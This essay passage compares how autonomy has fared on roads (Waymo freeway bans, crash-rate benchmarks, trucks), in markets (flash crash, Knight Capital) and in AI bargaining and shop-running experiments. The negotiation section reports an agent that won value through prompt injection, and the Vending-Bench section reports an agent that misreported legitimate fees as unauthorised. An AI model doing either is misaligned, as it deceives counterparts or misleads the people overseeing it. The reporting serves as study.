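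Another reason is that critical events happen less often on freeways, which leaves fewer chances to test how the car handles them, as Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann said in CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway* (2025). To be 95% confident that the car mishandles fewer than 1 in 100 of these events, Waymo would need to see it handle about 300 without a mistake. If these events happened once every 1,000 miles in a city and once every 20,000 miles on a freeway, that would take 300,000 miles in the city but six million on the freeway. Unpredictable people make city driving harder, but they also give Waymo more chances to improve the car and show that it can handle critical events. Waymo made up for some of the missing freeway experience with simulation and tests on closed courses.

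Freeways also make it harder for a self-driving car to stop safely when it can't continue. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo car, not qualified for freeways, that a routing error sent onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane because there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it over about two minutes, but there was a crash when another driver tried to pass. On a quiet city street, stopping might only have annoyed people.

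### A year of freeway service

Waymo's freeway service has since closed twice. The company paused it in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began restoring it in late July, as Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Its federal recall report in June described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it.

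California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesman cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo said the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

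Most of the incidents that led to the ban happened in construction zones, and these were mainly a problem of task complexity. The road layout had changed, and the cars failed to recognise the closure or to act on it. The workers behind the cones did nothing unpredictable, but their presence turned a navigation error into a serious safety risk. The police manoeuvre is closer to a problem with people, because the car had to work out what the officers wanted from how they were driving.

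Waymo's city service continued, with 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At the end of November 2026, paying passengers could therefore take a driverless Waymo through the crowded streets of San Francisco but not on the freeway to the city's airport.

### Driverless trucks

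Paxton writes that many self-driving truck companies and projects failed in the early 2020s, although highway trucking looks even easier to automate because it is mostly driving along a known route. Waymo had tested trucks on freeways with a specialist aboard, but in 2023 it put trucking aside to concentrate on taxis.

Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, though Aurora said the truck didn't need one. By June 2026 Aurora had covered 440,000 miles, compared with Waymo's 270 million. Aurora launched a second generation of trucks in July, and the company that fits them out hopes to produce them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*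 (2026). In October, Herger's *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45* (2026) still described driverless trucks as rare on public roads, while robotaxis were becoming commonplace.

Waymo had a five-year start and far more cars, so the gap in mileage is partly due to time and money. Trucks also face difficulties unrelated to other drivers' behaviour. A loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car and does more damage if it fails to. American rules also require the driver of a stopped truck to put out warning devices, which is a problem for a truck without a driver. Kodiak, one of Aurora's competitors, began driverless work on private oilfield roads in Texas, where its trucks could go slowly and met little traffic.

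### Why the roads opened in this order

Metros, ports and mines may have been automated early because they involve less unpredictable interaction with people, or because they have tidy surfaces and clear rules. Unpredictable interaction doesn't explain why driverless cars came to city streets before freeways, or why a car can cross San Francisco unaided while a robot struggles to tidy an empty bedroom. Task complexity explains the bedroom, but it also wrongly predicts that freeways would come before streets, unless rare events make freeways harder overall despite their simpler ordinary driving.

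How serious a mistake would be better explains what happened on the roads. In *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, an engineer who later worked at Tesla remembers a perfect demonstration drive in a Waymo car in about 2014, six years before the public service began. He says the gap between a demonstration and a product is especially wide where failure has very serious consequences. That fits the evidence from freeways and trucks, and the early success of vacuum cleaners. But it doesn't seem to fit metros, where a collision could kill hundreds of people.

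Metros fit better if the harm from a mistake includes what happens when the machine stops. A train that detects a problem can usually stop where it is, because the signals hold back the train behind. A mine truck can stop on the haul road, and a vacuum cleaner can switch off. A taxi on a city street can often pull over. Stopping on a freeway creates a new danger, because the drivers behind may not be able to avoid the car. Other people therefore matter a good deal on freeways, but more for this reason than because the car can't predict them.

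One weakness of this explanation is that it was fitted to nine dates after the event. Investment, wages and regulation also affected those dates, and nobody chose the settings at random. But freeway operators could test one of its predictions. If the lack of a safe place to stop is what holds driverless cars back, they should need fewer interventions and cause less harm on freeways with wide shoulders than on equally busy ones without them. The explanation makes no such prediction for household chores, because a robot that stops safely still hasn't finished the chore.

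## The crash record of driverless taxis

Waymo's taxis have now driven far enough on city streets to show which crashes remain when a machine drives. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to Waymo. About 182 crashes over that distance injured someone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 Waymo estimates human drivers would have had. About 3 crashes killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 estimated for human drivers.

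Waymo also sorts the crashes by type, so readers can compare those that involved other road users with those that didn't. The record measures safety risk more than difficulty, because Waymo runs driverless cars only where it already considers them safe enough.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human benchmark estimates how often people would crash if they drove the same distance on comparable roads. Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and state estimates of distance driven in the counties where its taxis operate. It then keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

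The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. A Waymo car that collides with another car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those cars, but it would look twice as dangerous if it were compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate for unreported crashes. It must report every crash with an alleged injury to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, but NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore multiplies the human rate by about 1.47, though the 32% is a national estimate and may not be accurate for every city. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's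 advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag fired are a useful check, because Waymo doesn't apply the correction to them and the reduction is still 82%.

The last step adjusts for where in each city the taxis drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3.2. If the taxis do 75% of their driving downtown, their crash rate should be compared with 6.5, which is what human drivers would average with that mix. Waymo makes this calculation with many small map areas instead of two. It can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

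On its own side, Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, as long as its car was in traffic and something touched it.

### Crashes with and without other road users

The table gives the injury crashes by type. The human figures are what the benchmark predicts for 271.3 million miles.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
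| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary, following a collision between others | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | 85% |

These add up to 167 Waymo crashes, about 15 short of the total. The missing ones are probably head-on and backing collisions, which both involve another vehicle. Waymo uses these two categories elsewhere but leaves them out of this list.

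If unpredictable people were this car's particular weakness, it should have improved on human drivers much less around pedestrians and crossing traffic than when it could only hit a kerb or a lamp post. The difference is small. With only two single-vehicle crashes to go on, the true reduction for that type could be anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%, which overlaps with the range of about 85% to 97% for pedestrians. The reduction is 96% at intersections, where forecasting other drivers matters most.

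The percentages depend on human failings as well as the car's abilities, though. People often crash alone because they are drunk, asleep or speeding, and a machine avoids those crashes without being especially good at handling the road. The 97% may overstate the car's ability more than the 93% does.

### Who ran into whom

Front-to-rear crashes are the largest exception, and Waymo's summary doesn't show which car hit the other. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, worked this out from the descriptions that companies file with the regulator. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers Waymo's driverless crashes to the end of 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Fifteen were front-to-rear crashes between two vehicles. The Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead in two of them and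 was hit from behind in the other thirteen.

Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended one another, but there were so few crashes that the true figure could be anywhere from 65% less often to 3% more often.

That split explains much of the 48%. An ordinary front-to-rear crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the 169 in the benchmark divide into roughly 85 of each. A car that never ran into anyone, but was hit from behind as often as any other car, would have about 85 crashes, and Waymo had 88. This calculation is rough because chain collisions don't divide so neatly. It also makes Waymo look worse at avoiding hits from behind than the IIHS figures do, which cover an earlier period and include crashes that hurt nobody.

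Airbag data are also consistent with Waymo's cars often being hit from behind, since front airbags rarely fire in a car struck that way. Among human drivers' crashes in which any vehicle's airbags fired, the driver's own airbags fired in about two-thirds. For Waymo's crashes, the share was about one-sixth.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a typical case. Shortly after midnight one day in June 2026, a Waymo car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when another car hit it from behind. A passenger in the taxi reported minor injuries. Better forecasts of other drivers, which help a car merge, could hardly have helped one waiting in a queue. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of California's reports from 2014 to 2017, when cars still had test drivers. In most of those crashes, too, another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, usually when it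 was stopped or nearly stopped.

Waymo's cars might provoke some of these crashes by braking where a human driver wouldn't, and the counts can't rule that out. But if this happened often, other drivers should hit Waymo's cars more often than they hit ordinary cars, and neither set of figures clearly shows that they do.

### Where the remaining injuries come from

About 99% of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes involved other road users, and only two did not. This seems to strongly support the view that people are the main danger.

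Much of that 99% reflects city traffic in general. In the benchmark, 951 of the 1,023 crashes, or 93%, also involve someone else. If Waymo had reduced every type of crash by exactly 82%, it would have had 13 single-vehicle crashes and 169 others, and the share would still be 93%. Only the rise from 93% to 99% reflects something specific to the car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out that a crash type whose rate falls by more than the overall rate also makes up a smaller share of the remaining crashes.

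In percentage terms, Waymo's cars have nearly as large an advantage over human drivers around most other people as they do on their own. But nearly all their remaining injury crashes involve other people, so further improvement would have to come mostly from preventing those. Eliminating the last single-vehicle crashes would lower Waymo's injury rate by about 1%, while halving the front-to-rear crashes would lower it by 24%.

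Neither figure gives the risk per encounter. A city taxi drives most of its miles near other people, and Waymo doesn't publish how many pedestrians or merging cars its taxis pass without incident.

A crash with another vehicle isn't necessarily the result of unpredictable behaviour, either. The taxi could misjudge a turn in front of a driver who is driving predictably. Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports and judged that the Waymo car was or might have been the main contributor in 10 of 64 driverless crashes. The other 54 were mostly caused by something other than the Waymo car. Other people's driving is thus the largest source of the remaining harm, but a good deal of that harm comes from ordinary inattention, which doesn't depend on drivers changing their behaviour around driverless cars.

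### San Francisco and Phoenix

If crowded streets were especially dangerous for driverless taxis, the taxis' injury rate should be higher in cities where human drivers' rate is higher. The rates below are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
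| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |

The human rate of injury crashes is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's is only 1.2 times as high. Waymo had roughly 55 injury crashes in San Francisco and 52 in Phoenix. With counts of that size, its true ratio probably lies between 0.8 and 1.8, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.2 and 3.4. Waymo's rate doesn't follow the human rate elsewhere either. It is highest in Los Angeles, where the human rate is second-lowest.

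One possible explanation is that dense traffic tires human drivers but not a machine that monitors every direction at once. This would be evidence against the idea that automation copes worst where there are the most people. But San Francisco also has steep hills, trams and double-parked trucks, so both task complexity and crowding vary in the comparison, and the car seems to cope with both.

The kind of crash Waymo still has may matter more, since nearly half of its injury crashes are front-to-rear and most of those seem to be other drivers hitting its cars from behind. Its injury crash rate in each city could therefore depend largely on how often local drivers fail to stop in time, which may have little to do with how crowded the pavements are. Slow traffic could also make collisions in San Francisco less severe.

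The crash rates for human drivers are less certain. Teoh and colleagues found the opposite order, with 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 4.63 in Phoenix. Differences in reporting partly explain this. Arizona asked drivers to report damage above $300, while California's threshold was $1,000, and Waymo (2025) notes that California's police records systematically miss crashes that only damage property. Counts of injury crashes mostly avoid this problem, but even for those, IIHS found nearly equal human rates, 1.27 in San Francisco and 1.33 in Phoenix.

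The two sources also define the cities differently. IIHS used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other places across the bay, while Waymo's taxis kept mostly to San Francisco itself in those years. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the streets where its taxis drive most, which is fairer in principle but makes the factor of 3.4 depend on Waymo's own adjustment. The result for Waymo's own taxis is better supported. In the IIHS data, their rate of police-reportable crashes was 1.4 times higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, again a modest difference.

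### Checks on the data

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and found a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with a margin of error from 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers. The overall reduction in injury crashes has changed little as the service has grown, from 80% after 7.1 million miles to 79% after 56.7 million and 82% after 271.3 million.

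The IIHS study is a preprint, but it comes from outside Waymo and uses a different method. Waymo raises the human figures to allow for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues kept the human figures unadjusted and removed minor crashes from the automated cars' record. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside when entering a car park. The three researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

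That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. Another seven Waymo crashes had injuries of unknown severity, or possibly none. Counting all seven as injury crashes, with the human figure unchanged, would lower the reduction to about 72%.

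The IIHS study is too small to confirm everything in Waymo's breakdown. It found one crash with a pedestrian, compared with about four expected for human drivers, and three with cyclists, compared with two or three. Both results are compatible with a large reduction or with none. Companies must also report very minor contact with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes these counts harder to compare. For now, the evidence that the car does as well around people on foot as it does alone comes mainly from Waymo. The IIHS study does support the front-to-rear pattern. Its findings on crash types also agree with *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an analysis for the regulator of 1,493 crashes involving automated vehicles.

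### Objections to the comparison

The average driver is easy to beat, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh agrees that this is part of the explanation, saying that Waymo's cars don't get drunk or distracted and, as far as IIHS knows, don't speed. Comparing the cars with the average driver is a poor test of skill, but it is still the right way to estimate what happens when taxis replace some of today's drivers.

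To judge skill, Waymo compares its system with a computer model of a sober driver who is watching the danger as it develops. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, reconstructed fatal collisions and simulated how the model and Waymo's system would have responded to another driver's dangerous behaviour. In every case Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury more than the model did. Waymo had earlier simulated fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had created the danger, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The remaining 18% is a rough measure of the danger that other people can create for a car that makes no serious mistake itself, though it comes from Waymo's simulations of crashes in one city.

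The comparison excludes freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, so its results don't apply to freeway driving. Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas IIHS studied. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides separate freeway benchmarks, but Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to use them.

The mileage is harder to check. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes but not its miles, and IIHS had to use the company's figure too. But only a very large error would change the main result. Overstating the mileage by 10% would turn a true reduction of about 80% into the published 82%. To hide a crash rate as bad as the human one, Waymo would have to claim more than five times the distance it drove. A wrong total also couldn't explain the differences between crash types, because it would change all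 the rates in the same proportion.

The crash record measures the safety of the cars and their remote staff together, because a car can request information from a person when it encounters something confusing. The published figures don't show how many crashes the staff prevented. If most requests concern blocked roads and odd layouts, the record could understate the failures caused by task complexity, and the staff's help would partly explain the very low number of single-vehicle crashes.

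Empty taxis also lower the injury figures, because they have nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no one aboard. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% only damaged property, compared with 55% of those involving occupied ones. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injuries.

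Fatal crashes are still too rare for a reliable comparison between Waymo and human drivers. At the human rate in the IIHS study, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, so Waymo would need to have almost none before anyone could be confident of a difference. Crash counts also leave out problems that don't cause a collision, such as taxis stalling in a blackout or driving past a stopped school bus.

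### Other companies' cars

All these rates are for Waymo, and other companies' cars may be much safer or much more dangerous. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. From 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all other companies. These counts include crashes with a test driver aboard.

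Cruise's cars had 38 such crashes without a driver in 2023, before the company stopped driverless service that October. As a rough comparison, human drivers in the San Francisco area, where most of Cruise's driverless crashes happened, had 38 such crashes per 14 million miles or so that year. Waymo drove 9.1 million miles across all its cities in all of 2023. Unless Cruise drove considerably further than Waymo in less time, its cars crashed more often than human drivers did.

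The kinds of crash differed too. Among police-reportable crashes of cars with no driver, side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's and 17% of Waymo's, while front-to-rear crashes made up 17% of Cruise's and 30% of Waymo's. IIHS judged that the Cruise car was or might have been the main contributor in 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. The samples are small and come from different places and years, but they are a reason not to assume that any driverless car will match Waymo's low crash rate at intersections. Teoh and colleagues want the regulator to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, and to separate miles with a driver from miles without one.

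## Trading, bargaining and selling to people

Nearly everyone on the road wants to avoid hitting a self-driving car, whereas participants in a financial market want to take a trading program's money. They study one another's habits, copy whatever works and bet against whatever is predictable. Programs still place most of the orders on the large stock and futures exchanges, which suggests that people who adapt are not the main obstacle to autonomy. AI agents have mostly lost money running small shops, a job that looks far easier than trading because most customers only want a snack.

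### What trading programs do

Most trading programs do one of two narrow jobs. The first is execution, which means carrying out a trade after a person has usually decided what to sell and why. A pension fund that offered a million shares all at once would push the price down, so a program sells them in small pieces over hours or days. The second is market making, which means offering all day to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and profiting from the difference.

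A market-making program constantly trades with people who have better information than it does. Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $101 or $99, and 10% of traders already know which. The rest buy or sell at random. When someone buys, the chance that the share is worth $101 rises from 50% to 55%, so the program should charge $100.10. At that price it loses 90 cents to each informed buyer and earns an average of 10 cents from each of the other buyers, who are nine times as common, so it breaks even. If 40% of traders were informed, it would have to charge $100.40 to break even.

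The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out this reasoning in 1985. It lets the program cope with hidden knowledge using only a rough estimate of how many traders are informed, without identifying them. When there is uncertainty, the program can widen the gap between its buying and selling prices or stop quoting.

Exchange rules make this possible by giving the program a structured setting, even though it is full of rivals. An order consists of little more than a share, a quantity, a price and whether to buy or sell. The exchange matches orders by fixed rules and a clearing house guarantees payment, so the program never has to judge whether the other side is honest. Nobody can plead with it, flatter it or claim to be its boss. The program also gets its results within seconds, and its developers have years of recorded trades to practise on.

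### Rivals who copy what works

In 2016 the finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured how much of a pattern's profit remains once other investors can read about it. They collected 97 characteristics that academic articles had found to predict American stock returns, such as a recent rise in price. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the stocks it predicted would do well and betting against those it predicted would do badly, then compared that return across three periods.

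| Period | Average return per month | Fall from the original study |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.58% | |
| After those years, before publication | 0.43% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.24% | 58% |

The patterns' returns fell by 26% before most investors could have read the article. Some of the patterns were partly luck, so some of their returns would have disappeared anyway. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that luck could explain and attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. Patterns kept more of their returns when they involved stocks that are costly or risky to trade, as one would expect if trading caused the fall.

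The effect may be peculiar to the United States. In 2020 Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller studied 39 stock markets and found a reliable fall after publication only there. Investors elsewhere could read the same journals, so knowing about a pattern doesn't seem to be enough to cause the fall. The pattern also has to be cheap to exploit.

A successful prediction can stop working once rivals act on it, as in matching pennies. This reduces human traders' profits as well as programs', and a program can usually find and test a replacement faster, so adaptation doesn't give people an advantage over machines in trading.

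### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Staff of two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), spent months reconstructing the trades. In *Crash Cart*, a statement on their report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) stressed that there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

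Then a large investor sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor could have arranged one block sale, hired a broker or managed the selling itself. It chose a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

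Under that rule, the program sells 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, on the assumption that heavy trading means the market can absorb more. If traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. The regulators' report describes how this went wrong.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling. High-speed trading firms and others buy. |
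| By 2:41 | The high-speed firms hold about 3,300 more contracts than they have sold, and their programs avoid holding many for long. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The firms sell about 2,000 contracts in competition with the program. The price falls 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The firms trade over 27,000 contracts, largely passing them back and forth, and buy only about 200 more than they sell. The price falls another 1.7%. |
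| 2:45:28 | The exchange's safety system stops trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers return, and the price starts to recover. |

The high-speed firms' trading raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, so the selling program sold faster. Meanwhile, traders who profit from price gaps between markets spread the fall from futures to shares. Many programs that normally quoted share prices detected abnormal movements and withdrew, which protected their owners but left few buyers. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, some at a cent a share, whose prices were at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

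The crash didn't require a fault in any of the programs. Each followed a rule that would have been reasonable if the others had behaved as usual, so the crash is a good example of interactive unpredictability, even though much of the interaction was between machines. According to the regulators' report, the same investor had made a sale of similar size earlier that year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The market was calmer during the earlier sale, so the crash can't be blamed entirely on the choice of program.

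A person may have contributed too. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone accepted them. Such orders mislead programs that use waiting orders to predict prices. He pleaded guilty the next year, though economists still disagree about how much his orders mattered that afternoon.

### Knight Capital

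Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. In its 2013 order against the firm, the Securities and Exchange Commission traced the loss to an installation error.

Knight used a program to break customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. To prepare for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange, its staff had to install new code on eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. That function used a running count of purchases to stop when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the count to another part of the program in 2005. When orders with the reused setting reached the server the technician had missed, the old function ran without the count and kept sending new orders.

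Knight's system made over four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, it had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the problem, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then malfunctioned in the same way.

The other traders behaved predictably, selling to a firm that kept buying and buying from one that kept selling. The error came from task complexity, specifically hidden facts about old software, although other people's readiness to trade turned it into a loss. Knight's router and the selling program of 2010 both lacked a limit. The 2010 program sold without regard to price, and Knight's router no longer tracked the quantity it had traded. A simple cap in either case would have prevented much of the damage, whatever the rest of the market did.

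### Bargaining in words

Bargaining consists almost entirely of argument, unlike trading on an exchange, which leaves no room for it. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition to find out what works when AI agents bargain with one another. The 253 participants, from more than 50 countries, each wrote instructions for an agent, tested them in practice negotiations over a used lamp, and revised them. Every agent then bargained with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so only the instructions differed.

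The final round had three scenarios. In one, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a chair, so every dollar the buyer saved was one the seller lost. In the other two, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, both sides could gain if each gave way on the issue it cared less about. Suppose the landlord values the rent at 60 points and the moving date at 40, and the tenant values them the other way round. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 50 points. If the landlord gets the rent it wants and the tenant gets the date it wants, each gets 60.

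Vaccaro and colleagues had another language model rate how much each agent's instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often, and in the scenarios with several issues they earned more points as a result. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less and dominant ones earned more. For example, an agent that reached a deal worth 50 points in 80% of its negotiations would average 40 points, while one that held out for 60 points and reached a deal in 60% would average 36. Because the contestants wrote their own instructions, the warm instructions may also have been better in other ways.

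The agent that claimed the most value cheated by hiding commands in its messages that made the opposing agent reveal what it was prepared to offer, a trick known as prompt injection. It then asked "how am I supposed to do that?" whenever an offer was worse than the figure it had extracted. The other agents rated it in the bottom 4% for what it was like to deal with, so it ranked poorly overall. The overall winner reasoned at length before each negotiation about its own goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities, and it had safeguards to keep that reasoning secret. It reached agreement 81% of the time and came in the top 7% for value claimed.

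Prompt injection resembles the attacks on KataGo because both exploit a weakness that ordinary play never exposes. A human seller would just find the message odd. The competition is therefore a fair test of how agents bargain with other agents, but a poor guide to how they bargain with people. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people bargain with the agents. They report 1,550 of these negotiations, only about six per contestant, and estimate that a reliable ranking would need 100 per agent. People's impressions of an agent tended to match other agents' impressions (r = 0.54), so warmth may help with people too. The paper doesn't report whether the agents or the people got better terms.

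Companies have let machines bargain with people for money where the choices are limited. In 2021, Walmart tried a chatbot from Pactum on 89 of its smaller suppliers. According to a *Harvard Business Review* article by Remko Van Hoek and colleagues, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. It saved Walmart an average of 1.5% and won longer payment terms. Walmart's buyers had no time to negotiate with suppliers of this size, so the trial shows that using the chatbot was better than not negotiating. The chatbot could offer only concessions that Walmart had approved in advance, so suppliers could refuse its terms but couldn't persuade it to offer others. Cicero's bargaining was similarly limited by the fixed rules of Diplomacy.

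### A simulated vending machine

Running a shop combines small-scale bargaining with a lot of planning. *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. A formula calculates sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week, so customers never speak to the agent, complain or ask for a discount.

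In five attempts, the best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200. The one person who tried the test made $844. But the agent's results varied widely. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered when it was still on its way, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. It searched for emergency contacts, sent an email headed "Critical Business Failure Imminent" and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charges as unauthorised. All this began with the agent's mistake about the delivery and involved no unpredictable customer.

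*AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulated test, lists several successors, including a version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year and has suppliers that may overcharge or deceive the agent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported in February 2026 that the model turned $500 into about $8,000, so by then an agent could run the simulated business profitably for a year despite dishonest suppliers.

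### The same trade with real customers

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea in an office lunchroom. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a shop with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's staff were the customers and could message Claudius. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as the shop's wholesaler. The shop lost money.

- **Mistakes that needed no help from customers.** Claudius told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. It raised a price because of high demand only once, and it went on charging $3 for a Coke Zero that stood beside a fridge where staff could take one for nothing. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and it merely promised to remember the request.
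- **Concessions that customers talked it into.** It handed out discount codes to people who asked, let others use them afterwards to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away. It offered staff a 25% discount although nearly all its customers were staff. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts, then brought them back within days.

The largest single loss falls into both groups. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius bought a large number of cubes and quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The customers created an odd demand, but a competent shopkeeper would have profited from it.

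*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on a second phase, describes how newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, took over. They could always see what each item had cost and could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting any, and counts this among the most useful changes. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, but this helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled.

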